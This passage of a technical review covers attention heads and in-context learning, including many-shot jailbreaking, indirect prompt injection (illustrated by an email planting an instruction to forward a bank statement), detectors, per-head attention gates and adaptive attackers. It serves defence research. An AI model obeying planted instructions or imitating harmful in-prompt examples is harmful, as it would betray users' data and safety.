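| With reversed exercises | −5.3 (+5.3) | −8.3 (−1.2) | −12.9 (+0.7) |
| With both | −19.2 (0.0) | −12.5 (0.0) | −8.7 (−4.0) |

Every model depended on its induction heads to some extent, but those trained only on natural text depended on them most. Sabry and Belz suggest that the exercises created heads that could replace one another. The smallest model's results are noisy, since removing random heads improved its performance by 17%. Sabry and Belz also did not protect function vector heads from removal, so some of the performance loss may come from heads that act as both induction heads and function vector heads.

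### Training a model not to copy

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) removed the reward for induction in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on ordinary text but ignored its errors on any token that completed a pair of tokens already seen in the same text. In "a red fox chased another red fox", the second "fox" does not count because "red fox" has appeared before. This rule excluded 32% of the training tokens.

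After 5,000 training steps, an ordinary model could continue a repeated random sequence with 93.7% accuracy, compared with 13.3% for the new model. A control that ignored the same number of tokens at random scored 93.5%, so the difference came from which tokens the new model ignored. Only one of the new model's 128 heads scored above 80% on an induction test at any point in training, compared with 12 in the ordinary model.

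The new model largely kept its ability to learn from examples. On 34 tasks that ask for new answers, such as naming a country's capital, it averaged 19.5%, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary model. When no example in the prompt shared the test question's answer, the new model scored higher, at 22.1% compared with 15.1%. Function vector heads still formed, and these tasks still depended on them. This weakens the idea that models must first develop strong induction heads to form function vector heads, though some weak induction remained.

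The new model did worse on tasks where copying is useful. On three tasks about whole sentences, in which the right answer often appears among the examples, accuracy fell from 39.2% to 9.4%. A model trained this way would probably also be bad at quoting a document. The new model was much worse at predicting ordinary text, too. Its loss after 5,000 steps was 3.76, against 2.67 for the ordinary model, which means the ordinary model typically gave the correct token about three times as much probability.

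### What ordinary instruction tuning does to the heads

Most chat models have already been through extensive training of the whole model to follow instructions. In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) compared three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters before and after this training, using prompts with a false statement that contradicts the model's stored knowledge. The table shows how often each model repeated the false statement.

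| Model | One false sentence: before | One false sentence: after | Persuasive false passage: before | Persuasive false passage: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100% | 87.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

Instruction tuning greatly reduced the effect of a bare assertion on the models, but barely changed the effect of a well-written falsehood. The tuning therefore offers little protection, because anyone who can plant one false sentence in a document can usually plant a paragraph.

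The training seems to have adjusted existing heads rather than recruited new ones. Of the ten heads that most influenced the choice of answer, eight or nine were the same before and after training. Suppressing the five strongest context heads made every model follow the false sentence less, while suppressing random heads in late layers had almost no effect. Pandere and colleagues expect edits designed for a base model to also work in its chat version. It is plausible that the same heads could be targeted, but the strength of an edit would need to be retuned, because the same ablation had a smaller effect after instruction tuning.

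### Many-shot jailbreaking

Learning from examples is dangerous when the examples are harmful. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its safety training taught it to refuse. In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker fills a long prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, and the model continues the pattern.

The effect grows predictably. In 2024, Anil and colleagues found that it follows a power law, and Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, found the same in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. If $L$ is the model's average loss per token on a harmful answer and $n$ is the number of examples, then

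$$L(n) = C\,n^{-\alpha}.$$

A lower loss means the harmful answer is more likely. With made-up values of $C = 2$ and $\alpha = 0.3$, one example gives a loss of 2, or a typical token probability of 14%. Eight examples reduce the loss to 1.07 and raise the probability to 34%. If a defence only increases $C$, the attack needs more examples but still succeeds with a long enough prompt. Reducing $\alpha$ to zero would stop extra examples from helping, but Anil and colleagues found that fine-tuning changed only $C$.

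Ackerman and Panickssery tested two defences. The first, input cleaning, removes the special markers that separate a user's words from the assistant's, so an attacker has to invent substitutes. The second, fine-tuning, updated the whole model on about 4,000 examples. Some were attacks that ended in a proper refusal or a polite answer, and half of these attacks used invented markers. Others were normal conversations and number puzzles, included to preserve the model's usual abilities.

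The table shows the percentage of responses rated appropriate, averaged over two AI judges. Prompts contained 48 harmful examples, or 28 for the third set of questions.

| Behaviour in the examples | No defence | Cleaning | Fine-tuning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering harmful questions, set 1 | 55 | 99 | 98 | 98 |
| Answering harmful questions, set 2 | 71 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| Answering harmful questions, set 3 | 79 | 100 | 96 | 100 |
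| Insulting the user | 4 | 37 | 99 | 99 |

Cleaning slowed the growth of the effect for harmful questions but not for insults. Fine-tuning stopped the growth on three of the four sets, which Ackerman and Panickssery attribute to including invented markers in the training data. On the first set of questions, more examples still made harmful answers more likely, though the increase was slower. They project that the attack would begin to work there at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens, which they describe as four times the model's context window. But Ma and Okazaki ran the same model with 128,000 tokens, so the projected attack would fit, and fine-tuning may have only postponed the problem for that set.

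Ordinary few-shot learning appeared unharmed. Ackerman and Panickssery showed the fine-tuned model up to 64 examples of strings of ones and zeros labelled "odd" or "even" digit by digit, and it learned the rule as well as it had before fine-tuning. This result is encouraging but narrow, because the training data included number puzzles and they ran no comparable test on language tasks. The fine-tuned model refused fewer harmless requests than the original, but in long friendly conversations the judges preferred the original model's replies by more than two to one, apparently for their style.

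### Few defences work on heads or activations

Little research uses attention heads or activations to defend against harmful examples in the prompt, and the most direct attempt failed. Ackerman and Panickssery tried steering with vectors meant to help the model distinguish a user's text from its own. They varied the vector, the layer and the strength, but every version either had no effect or disrupted both the attack and normal learning from the prompt. Adding the vectors during fine-tuning did not reliably improve on fine-tuning alone.

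*Attention Slipping* (2025) reports that attention drifts away from the harmful request during several kinds of jailbreak, including the many-shot kind. To counter the drift, it proposes sharpening attention within the user's prompt, which changes attention generally rather than in a specific circuit. *ASGuard* (2025) rescales the outputs of identified attention heads and then fine-tunes the model, with randomly chosen heads as a control. It targets jailbreaks other than many-shot ones, such as those that exploit a change of grammatical tense, so it doesn't show whether editing heads could stop a model from imitating harmful examples.

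### One refusal at the end

A single good example can counteract many bad ones without any training. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add the same short text, containing one harmful request and a refusal, after every user's request. On one set of harmful requests, this reduced the attack success rate from 63.5% to 4.2% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 39.5% to 3.5% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rate fell from about 10% to between 4% and 5%.

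The defence held as the number of harmful examples rose from 32 to 256. The published success rates without it are inconsistent. Chen and colleagues report 39.5% for Qwen with 32 examples, but their test of different lengths shows 22% with 32 examples and 39.5% only with more.

Side effects were small. Llama wrongly refused 9.2% of harmless requests on one test, up from 9.0%, and its scores for general knowledge, reasoning and long documents fell by less than one point. None of these tests was designed to measure whether the model can still learn a new task from examples.

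Chen and colleagues explain the attack as a temporary form of fine-tuning. As they added up to 16 harmful examples before a fixed harmful request, the model's internal state at the end of the request moved steadily from the region typical of harmful requests towards the region typical of harmless ones. On their account, each harmful example pushes the state towards the harmless region, and the safety example pushes it back.

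The second half of that account has a problem, because these models read only earlier text. An example placed after the request can't change the model's internal state at the request, only what happens afterwards, when the model begins its reply. Position also mattered a great deal. The attack still succeeded 58% of the time with the safety example at the start of the prompt and 42.5% of the time with it in the middle. The simplest explanation is that the model imitates the most recent example, which is now a refusal.

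## Can attention edits stop a model obeying instructions in untrusted text?

Attention edits can make a model far less likely to obey instructions planted in untrusted text, but none of them stops every attack. *Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the best results. Its method sets how much each attention head reads from untrusted text, and it trains 46,080 numbers in a 70-billion-parameter model without changing the original weights. In a 20-billion-parameter model, it cut the success rate of the strongest trained attacker from 97% to 10%. Attackers with full access to that model still succeeded, though they needed about three times as much computation.

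### An email that gives orders

Suppose a user asks an assistant that can send email to summarise the day's messages. One message is a plumber's quote for a new boiler, and it ends with an instruction for any AI that reads it to forward the user's latest bank statement to an outside address. A good summary would include the price of the boiler and perhaps warn the user about the instruction. If the assistant forwards the statement, the prompt injection has succeeded.

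This is *indirect* prompt injection, because the attacker plants the instruction in text the model will read, such as an email, a web page or a shared document, rather than typing it to the model as in direct prompt injection.

The user needs the price, so the assistant can't skip the message. The goal, usually called instruction–data separation, is for the model to use untrusted text as information without obeying instructions in it. Neither removing retrieval heads nor strengthening stored answers with PH3 or JuICE can achieve this.

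### Heads that turn away from the user's request

Some attention heads react strongly to a planted instruction. Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Tracker*, looked for them by asking GPT-4 for 30 random sentences and adding a simple planted instruction to a copy of each. They then measured how much attention each head paid to the user's instruction from the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers. They kept a head if

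$$\mu_{\text{clean}} - 4\sigma_{\text{clean}} > \mu_{\text{attack}} + 4\sigma_{\text{attack}},$$

where $\mu$ is the head's average attention to the user's instruction and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. For example, a head that averages 0.60 on clean text and 0.20 during an attack, with standard deviations of 0.04 and 0.05, passes narrowly (0.44 against 0.40).

Only about 0.3% of heads in Llama-3-8B were selected, or roughly three of its 1,024. Low average attention from these heads to the user's instruction suggests an attack. Hung and colleagues measured how well this signal detects attacks by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random attack a higher suspicion score than a random clean text. Guessing gives 0.5. On two datasets of short prompts, the AUROC was 0.97 to 1.00 in five models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Using every head in Llama-3-8B instead of only the selected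 ones lowered the AUROC on one dataset from 0.99 to 0.82.

Attacks that succeeded more often also drew more attention away from the user's instruction. Hung and colleagues think this shift is why models obey instructions in untrusted text. That is plausible, but their evidence is a correlation, which is enough to help detect attacks but doesn't show that editing attention would stop them.

The alarm also works much worse on longer, more realistic inputs. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kawasaki and Lee, 2026) tested it on AgentDojo, where a model carries out tasks using tools such as a bank account or a Slack workspace, and the planted instructions are in the tools' output. The average AUROC over the same five models was 0.57, compared with 0.97 on short prompts. Choosing the heads with examples from AgentDojo raised it only to 0.62.

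One reason is that the selection rule keeps only heads that pay less attention to the user's instruction during an attack, but about 42% of heads in Qwen2-1.5B paid more attention to it on AgentDojo. Kawasaki and Lee built a detector that uses every head and gives more weight to those that are better at separating attacks from clean text. It scored 0.94 on AgentDojo after training on AgentDojo examples, but 0.62 to 0.65 after training on other data. In Qwen2-1.5B, the heads that mattered on AgentDojo were also mostly different from those that mattered elsewhere. Kawasaki and Lee had only 51 AgentDojo cases, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a developer can't assume that heads found with short prompts will be the right ones for an agent.

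### Switching off instruction following

If a model used a separate set of heads to follow instructions, a developer could switch those heads off. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such a set exists in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. It used six of Todd and colleagues' tasks, such as turning a singular noun into a plural, and presented each one through either ten worked examples or a written instruction.

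Nam and colleagues gave each head a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the head's output. They trained the gates to make the model fail with one kind of prompt while still succeeding with the other. They trained on five tasks and tested on the sixth. The table shows percentage accuracy when the sixth task was forming plurals.

| Ability the gates remove | Written instruction | Worked examples |
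|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 98 |
| Following instructions | 0 | 92 |
| Learning from examples | 21 | 0 |

The first edit separated the two abilities almost perfectly, but the second seriously damaged the ability it was meant to keep. Across the six tasks, instruction following survived the removal of learning from examples in three, and learning from examples survived the removal of instruction following in four. The two abilities therefore use partly different heads, but how well they can be separated depends on the task.

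There may be no fixed list of instruction-following heads, because a head's importance seems to depend on which other heads are active. Nam and colleagues repeated a simpler version of their search ten times on grammar, commonsense and mathematics questions. About 84% of heads seemed to help or hurt in at least one run, but on grammar and commonsense questions, fewer than 5% helped in every run in most models.

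Even with a perfect list of the heads that follow instructions, switching them off would not solve the email problem, because the model would ignore the user's request as well as the attacker's. A useful edit has to depend on where the text came from, so it has to change what the heads read.

### Turning up the trusted text

The simplest such edit increases attention to trusted instructions. In PASTA, from *Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (2023), a user marks the important parts of a prompt, and selected heads attend less to everything else. A developer selects these heads by trying the edit on one head at a time on several small training tasks and keeping the heads that rank near the top on all of them. InstABoost, from *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues, 2025), instead increases attention to the instruction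 in every head.

The arithmetic is the same for both. If a head gives the marked text a share $\pi$ of its attention and the edit multiplies that text's weight by $M$ relative to the rest, the new share is

$$\pi' = \frac{M\pi}{M\pi + 1 - \pi}.$$

Setting $M = 10$ raises an attention share of 0.1 to 0.53. Guardieiro and colleagues tested InstABoost with $M$ up to 20. They ran PASTA with a setting equivalent to $M = 100$, which would raise the same share to 0.92.

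Boosting makes models follow instructions better. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, InstABoost raised the success rate for expressing a requested emotion from 69% with the written instruction alone to 88%, and for adopting a persona from 86% to 92.5%. InstABoost made little or no difference to answering factual questions or avoiding toxic language.

Too much boosting makes a model ignore the rest of its prompt. SpotLight, another method in the comparison, guarantees the instruction a minimum share of attention. At a SpotLight setting of 0.4, a model instructed to sound sad and asked how to define art expressed sadness but didn't mention art. InstABoost's answers stayed relevant even at $M = 19$. In the boiler example, an assistant with too much boosting might write the summary the user requested but leave out the price.

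Guardieiro and colleagues also analysed boosting in a simplified model of rule-following. If $m$ trusted rules and $k$ competing rules apply at the same time, boosting by a factor of $M$ means that the competing text must push harder to override the trusted rules, by a factor of

$$\frac{mM + k}{m + k}.$$

With $M = 10$, the factor is 5.5 when there is one rule on each side, but only 1.9 when one trusted rule competes with nine others. If real models behave similarly, boosting would give less protection in a long document with many planted instructions.

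Their 15 tasks did not include prompt injection, but the jailbreak tests show that boosting is not a defence in itself. Boosting helps whoever wrote the marked text, so choosing what to mark is a security decision. In these tests, the boosted instruction was meant to overcome the model's safety training. It worked in 59% of cases with InstABoost and in none with the written instruction alone. A random steering vector worked in 82.5%, so these refusals may have been easy to disrupt.

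### Catching an injection before it works

Other defences use attention to find the planted instruction and then remove it or refuse the whole input. Rennervate, the method of *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Zhong, Miao and colleagues, 2025), judges each token of the untrusted text separately:

1. Record how much each head attends to the token as the model generates a response.
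2. Combine these figures, with learned weights for the heads and for the tokens of the response, into a score for how likely the token is to belong to a planted instruction.
3. Average each score with those of neighbouring tokens, so that a single odd word has less effect.
4. Delete the tokens that still look suspicious. If enough of them stand in a row, report an injection.

In the email example, this would ideally delete the line about the bank statement and keep the boiler's price. Zhong and colleagues built a dataset of 100,000 injections covering 300 language tasks. In tests with five models and six datasets, Rennervate beat 15 commercial and academic defences at detecting and removing injections. The researchers also report that it remains effective against kinds of attack it was not trained on, and against attackers who know about the defence. Rennervate does not change the model,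 but the developer needs access to the model's attention.

Many detectors block any input that contains a planted instruction, even if the model would have ignored it. *BASIS* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reduces these unnecessary blocks by checking both whether the text contains a planted instruction and whether the model would obey it. Both checks use a single measurement for each attention head, which is its attention to the developer's instructions divided by its total attention to those instructions and the untrusted text.

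Each question has its own simple classifier, which adds up these shares with learned weights. Qin and colleagues trained the first classifier on both clean and attacked inputs, and the second on only attacked inputs, labelled by whether the model had obeyed. The system blocks an input only if both answers are yes.

They found the first question almost trivial. BASIS and Attention Tracker both scored a perfect AUROC of 1.000 in six models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The two detectors differed on the second question. Qwen3-8B was tested with six prompts for judging the sentiment of a text. With one of the two weakest prompts, 178 of 500 attacks succeeded without a defence. BASIS let 8 of these through and needlessly blocked about 40 of the other 322 inputs. Attention Tracker stopped all 178 but also blocked all 322. With the two strongest prompts, the model resisted all 500 attacks by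 itself, so anything a detector blocked was blocked unnecessarily.

BASIS also found that detecting an injection and predicting whether the model will obey it depend on mostly different heads. In Qwen3-8B, about ten heads were enough for detection, while prediction took 100 to 300. That fits the idea that a model can register a planted instruction without following it. But Qin and colleagues obtained these results on tasks such as translation and summarisation, and Kawasaki and Lee's results suggest that attention-based detectors need separate testing on long agent tasks.

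### A gate for each source

Shilov and colleagues let training decide how much each head should read from each source. Before the model runs, the application gives every token one of three labels:

- *trusted*, for the developer's instructions, the user's request and the model's own output
- *untrusted*, usually for anything a tool returns, such as an email or a web page
- *template*, for the markers that separate the parts of a conversation

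Each head has a small table with one trained number for every pair of labels. If a token at position $i$ has label $c_i$ and reads from position $j$ with label $c_j$, its attention becomes

$$\tilde a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}\,\sigma(g_{c_i c_j})}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}\,\sigma(g_{c_i c_k})},$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the head's usual attention score, $g$ is the trained number and $\sigma$ converts it into a gate between 0 and 1. A gate near 0 almost blocks the text, much like attention masking.

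Suppose a head gives the user's request and a planted instruction a weight of 5 each, before scaling the weights to add up to 1. A gate of 1 on trusted text and 0.1 on untrusted text changes these weights to 5 and 0.5. The user's request then gets 5 ÷ 5.5, or 91%, of the attention. If both gates were 0.1, the split would stay equal, because only the ratio between gates matters.

With three labels, each head has nine gates. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct has 80 layers of 64 heads, so it needs 80 × 64 × 9 = 46,080 gates. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, needs 18,432, including gates for an option in its design that lets a head attend to nothing.

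The gates depend on a token's label, not its content, so a head that pays little attention to untrusted text will miss the boiler's price as well as the attacker's instruction. The method relies on heads having different functions, so that some can still retrieve the price while the heads that would make the model follow the instruction can't attend to it.

Each training example pairs two responses to a prompt that contains a user's request and a planted instruction. The preferred response follows the request, and the rejected one follows the planted instruction. Training uses direct preference optimisation, as in RetMask, but updates only the gates. The gates all start at the same value, so the model's behaviour is initially unchanged.

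Shilov and colleagues compared the gates with two other defences. SecAlign trains a model on the same kind of preference pairs but changes far more of it, adding 349 million parameters to the Llama model. ASIDE marks untrusted text by rotating its token vectors by 90 degrees before the first layer, then fine-tunes the whole model to work with the rotated vectors.

### Fixed attacks and trained attackers

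A defence that works well against a fixed set of attacks can still fail against an attacker who adapts to it. Shilov and colleagues therefore trained language models to attack a chosen target, improving by trial and error. They tested these attackers on 100 new goals from InjecAgent, a set of tool-use tasks. An attack succeeded if the target's first tool call was to the attacker's tool. The table shows attack success rates in percent.

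| Model | Fixed attacks | Strongest trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, undefended | 0 | 97 |
| GPT-OSS-20B with SecAlign | 0 | 85 |
| GPT-OSS-20B with gates | 0 | 10 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, undefended | 16 | 99 |
| Llama-3.3-70B with SecAlign | 5 | 82 |
| Llama-3.3-70B with gates | 0 | 1 |

Testing with only the fixed attacks would have suggested that GPT-OSS-20B needs no defence. The gated version also did better than GPT-5.6 Luna, a commercial OpenAI model, against which the strongest attacker succeeded 36% of the time.

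In both model families, the attacker that did best against the gates had trained against SecAlign. The attacker that trained directly against the gated GPT-OSS-20B succeeded only 3% of the time. Shilov and colleagues suggest that it succeeded too rarely during training to learn much. If they are right, an attacker that succeeded more often early in training might do considerably better than 10%.

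White-box attackers, who have full access to the model's weights and gates, did succeed. The next table shows how much computation they needed to break half the test cases in GPT-OSS-20B, in units of $10^{16}$ arithmetic operations per case.

| Test | Undefended and SecAlign | Gates |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 2.2–2.3 | 6 |
| InjecAgent | 0.85–0.95 | 3.0 |

The gates made attacks take 2.6 to 3.6 times as much effort. That is a real improvement over SecAlign, which barely made them harder, but a determined attacker could probably manage the extra effort. The access these attacks need is also realistic for open models, whose weights anyone can download.

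Adapting the attack to the defence made it far more successful. On InjecAgent, the adapted attack succeeded more than 50% of the time, while an earlier white-box attack that had not been adapted to the gates succeeded only 2% of the time with the same budget. For Llama-3.3-70B, there is too little evidence to rank the defences. The adapted attack succeeded in 12 of 20 cases against the undefended model, 6 with SecAlign and 7 with gates.

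### What the gates cost

The gates sometimes lower a model's task performance. The table shows results for Llama-3.3-70B on two sets of agent tasks, with fixed attacks. "Tasks completed" is the percentage completed without an attack.

| | Undefended | SecAlign | Gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: tasks completed | 53.7 | 67.0 | 58.5 |
| AgentDojo: attack success rate | 23.1 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| AgentDyn: tasks completed | 33.7 | 41.7 | 18.3 |
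| AgentDyn: attack success rate | 18.5 | 5.4 | 1.4 |

On AgentDyn, which covers shopping, GitHub and daily life, the gated model completed about half as many tasks as the undefended one. SecAlign let more attacks succeed but made the model more useful. A developer could reasonably prefer SecAlign for such tasks if attacks are likely to be unsophisticated.

Training strength affects both how many attacks succeed and how many tasks the model completes. Shilov and colleagues trained four sets of gates for GPT-OSS-20B. The strictest set cut the attack success rate on AgentDyn from 38.2% to 0.9%, but also cut the share of tasks completed when there was no attack from 58.3% to 41.7%. The gentlest set kept task completion at 55.0% but let 8.9% of attacks succeed. Their main results for this model use the strictest set, so the 10% figure for trained attackers comes with the larger drop in completed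 tasks.

With ASIDE, the model mostly stopped making working tool calls, so it completed about 10% of AgentDojo tasks and none of the AgentDyn tasks. This may not be a fair test of the original method, because Shilov and colleagues had to adapt ASIDE to GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model, which it was not designed for.

### Does each head need its own gate?

A single gate shared by every head would be much simpler and need no training. Shilov and colleagues tried this in GPT-OSS-20B at four strengths. The table gives their AgentDojo results, in percent, for the three strongest settings. The second column shows how much of its usual weight untrusted text keeps, relative to trusted text.

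| Edit | Weight kept | Tasks completed during attacks | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 53.6 | 23.8 |
| Same gate for all heads | 24 | 60.8 | 11.1 |
| Same gate for all heads | 9 | 50.8 | 1.5 |
| Same gate for all heads | 4 | 22.6 | below 0.4 |
| Learned gates | varies by head | 59.6 | 1.1 |

Mild suppression helped on both measures, presumably because the model worked less on planted tasks. But a shared gate strong enough to stop nearly all the attacks also hid information the model needed. The learned gates stopped slightly more attacks than the 9% setting, and the model completed nine percentage points more tasks with them. This is the clearest evidence that the differences between heads matter, and it suggests that boosting an instruction equally in every head, as InstABoost does, would be a weaker defence than gates trained for each head.

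### Learning from examples

Training a model to ignore instructions in data can also damage few-shot learning, because worked examples contain questions that the model isn't supposed to answer. The table shows percentage accuracy on standard tests with the examples and the final question in one message. Shilov and colleagues tested ASIDE only on GPT-OSS-20B.

| Test | Undefended | SecAlign | ASIDE | Gates |
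|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B: MMLU, five examples | 82.3 | 54.4 | 74.1 | 80.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B: MMLU-Pro, five examples | 68.3 | 59.4 | 52.1 | 67.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B: MMLU-Pro, five examples | 56.3 | 16.1 | – | 54.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B: GSM8K, one example | 93.7 | 2.0 | – | 93.2 |

The Llama model with SecAlign often answered one of the examples instead of the final question. When Shilov and colleagues put each example in a separate turn of the conversation, the model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro rose from 16.1% to 54.0%. They think the model learned a shortcut because SecAlign's training data contained only single requests, and that adjusting only the gates leaves less room for such shortcuts. More varied training data might also fix the problem with SecAlign.

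The test was easier than these figures suggest, because Shilov and colleagues marked all the text as trusted, so the gates on untrusted text were never active. The results show that users can still teach the model with their own examples, but not whether it can learn from examples in a retrieved document, such as a company's guide to labelling support tickets, where it would have to infer a task from untrusted text. Because the gates act only on untrusted text, they also don't defend against many-shot jailbreaking by the user, whose harmful examples would count as trusted.

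### Resisting an attack without reporting it

A user would probably want to know that an email contained planted instructions. Shilov and colleagues tested whether GPT-OSS-20B would flag such instructions while summarising emails, using real attacks from a public competition. Most of the learned gates shift attention towards trusted text, but a minority shift it towards untrusted text. The researchers tested each group separately.

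| Active gates | Sent the attacker's email (%) | Flagged the injection (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86 | 11.0 |
| All | 0.37 | 3.1 |
| Only those favouring trusted text | 0.31 | 3.6 |
| Only those favouring untrusted text | 0.32 | 28.2 |

With all the gates active, the model obeyed injections less often but also flagged far fewer of them, because the training data rewarded following the user and gave no credit for warnings. The version in the last row is encouraging. It obeyed about as rarely as the others and flagged more than twice as many injections as the undefended model. This fits the finding from BASIS that noticing an injection and obeying it depend on different heads. But obedience was below 1% in every row, so the test is weak evidence of how well that version would resist a trained attacker.

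The gates seem to help the model distinguish user text from tool outputs. Shilov and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict from GPT-OSS-20B's activations whether a token came from the user or a tool. The classifiers recognised tool outputs much more reliably in the gated model, and planted instructions looked less like user text to them.

### What the gates leave open

An attacker can sometimes succeed without planting an instruction. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the assistant to pay a bill saved in a file, so the assistant has to take the amount and account number from untrusted text. If someone had changed the account number, there would be no planted instruction to ignore, and a model working as intended would pay the wrong person. The gates' training doesn't penalise believing false statements. It also doesn't address ordinary distraction, which masking intrusion heads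 is meant to reduce.

Some users want the model to follow instructions in outside text. Another AgentDojo task asks the assistant to do everything on a to-do list at a web address, and Shilov and colleagues give installing software as a further example. If the application marks the list as untrusted, the gates may prevent the model from doing what the user asked, but if it marks the list as trusted, anyone who can edit the page can instruct the assistant. Better gates would not resolve this, because the right behaviour depends on what the user has authorised.

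The application also has to label text correctly, and a single source often mixes trusted and untrusted text. In tests with web pages from Reddit and GitLab, Shilov and colleagues marked buttons and menus as trusted and everything that users could write as untrusted. That is feasible for two known websites but much harder for the whole web. An email from the user's manager might contain a legitimate request above a forwarded message from a stranger. The model's own output always counts as trusted, so if an agent copies part of an untrusted page into its notes, the copy loses the untrusted label that the gates depend on.

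## Why do edits to attention heads fail or have side effects?

Edits to attention heads often fail because later parts of the model partly compensate for the change. Edits have side effects because many heads have more than one function, and because an edit can give later layers inputs unlike any they received in training. Even when a test correctly finds the heads involved in a behaviour, those heads may not be the best place to change it.

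### When later parts compensate

Self-repair occurs when later parts of a model offset the removal of an earlier part. Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the right answer's logit, but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2. Later parts have made up the other 0.3, so anyone who looks only at the output will underestimate the head's role.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) measured self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. On 1,209 prompts about known facts, such as which sport a player is famous for, the researchers replaced the output of one whole attention layer with its output on other prompts. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the model, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit on average. Part of this recovery came from another attention layer contributing more, and the rest came from late feed-forward blocks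 suppressing the leading answer less than they normally do. The model was trained without dropout, a method that randomly disables parts of a network during training and that earlier researchers had suspected of causing self-repair.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads instead and used ordinary text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B. For each head, they focused on the 2% of tokens where its direct contribution to the right answer was largest. The model partly compensated for the loss of many heads in later layers, but the amount varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes it overcompensated and predicted the token better without the head. They also mention, without a formal test, that the model doesn't seem to compensate for the loss of induction heads. That would fit the severe damage from removing only ten of them.

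Some of the repair occurs because a model divides its final vector by a number proportional to the vector's length before calculating the logits. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the division enlarges whatever is left. If the vector shrinks by about 2%, a logit of 15 gains 0.3. Rushing and Nanda's rough estimate is that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct contribution. Rescaling also enlarges competing logits, so it does much less to restore the right answer's lead. In this example, a lead of 3 would grow by only 0.06.

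### Finding the backups

Compensation can involve more heads than the original circuit. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied the sentence "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 small completes with "Mary" partly through three heads that copy the name. Removing all three lowered Mary's lead over John only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, because eight other heads roughly tripled their direct contribution. Preventing those eight from responding to the removal lowered the lead by a further 0.57 logits.

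To find such backups, they measured the effect of removing each remaining head, first with the three main heads in place and then without them, and ranked the heads by how much the effect grew. This ranking separated the known backups from other heads with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best score based only on the intact model. They also tried the method on induction circuits in eight other models. It beat a random choice of heads in all eight, but beat taking the next-ranked induction heads in only five. A developer whose edit fails could therefore start by adding the next-ranked heads to the original list.

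Self-repair may be weaker in larger models. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, gave the same kind of sentence to six Pythia models trained on the same data. In each model, they removed enough retrieval heads to reduce direct support for the right name over the wrong one by 0.5 logits. The 410-million-parameter model made up the whole loss, while 0.38 of it remained in the 12-billion-parameter model.

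Larger models still had useful backups. In a similar test on the 12-billion-parameter model, the direct loss was 0.85, but the model's lead fell by only 0.58. When Gupta and colleagues prevented selected backup heads from responding, the lead fell by 0.88. However, many heads responded in this model, and some may have worked against each other.

An edit that looks weak in a small model could therefore work better in a larger one, but accidental damage could also be worse. The evidence comes from one kind of sentence. It also differs from McGrath and colleagues' result, as the Pythia model closest in size to theirs repaired only about a third of its loss. McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers and tested stored facts, which may explain the difference.

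### Does a backup switch on?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair happens because some components constantly oppose a signal in proportion to its strength, not because a backup switches on. On their account, removing the signal also removes the opposition, which looks like a repair.

They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the verdict. They set these neurons to values between their normal activity ($\lambda = 1$) and their activity on the opposite kind of statement ($\lambda = -1$), and measured how much later components supported the verdict. The contribution $E$ of most components followed a straight line,

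$$E(\lambda) = b + \gamma\lambda.$$

If $b = 1$ and $\gamma = -3$, for example, a component lowers the correct verdict's score by 2 in the normal model but raises it by 1 at the midpoint, where the signal is gone. Of 81 components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those opposed the signal in this way. Lines fitted to three settings predicted results at other settings fairly well.

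If compensation grows steadily, a developer can try an edit at a few strengths and estimate its effect at others, but those tests could miss a backup that takes over suddenly. Gong and colleagues call their eight backup heads dormant, but these heads already contributed to the answer before the removal, and their response grew as more of the main heads were removed, which fits gradual compensation. Ahmad and colleagues also tested the heads involved in the name task. Seven of the ten heads that their edit could affect followed a straight line, and the other three could involve a different mechanism.

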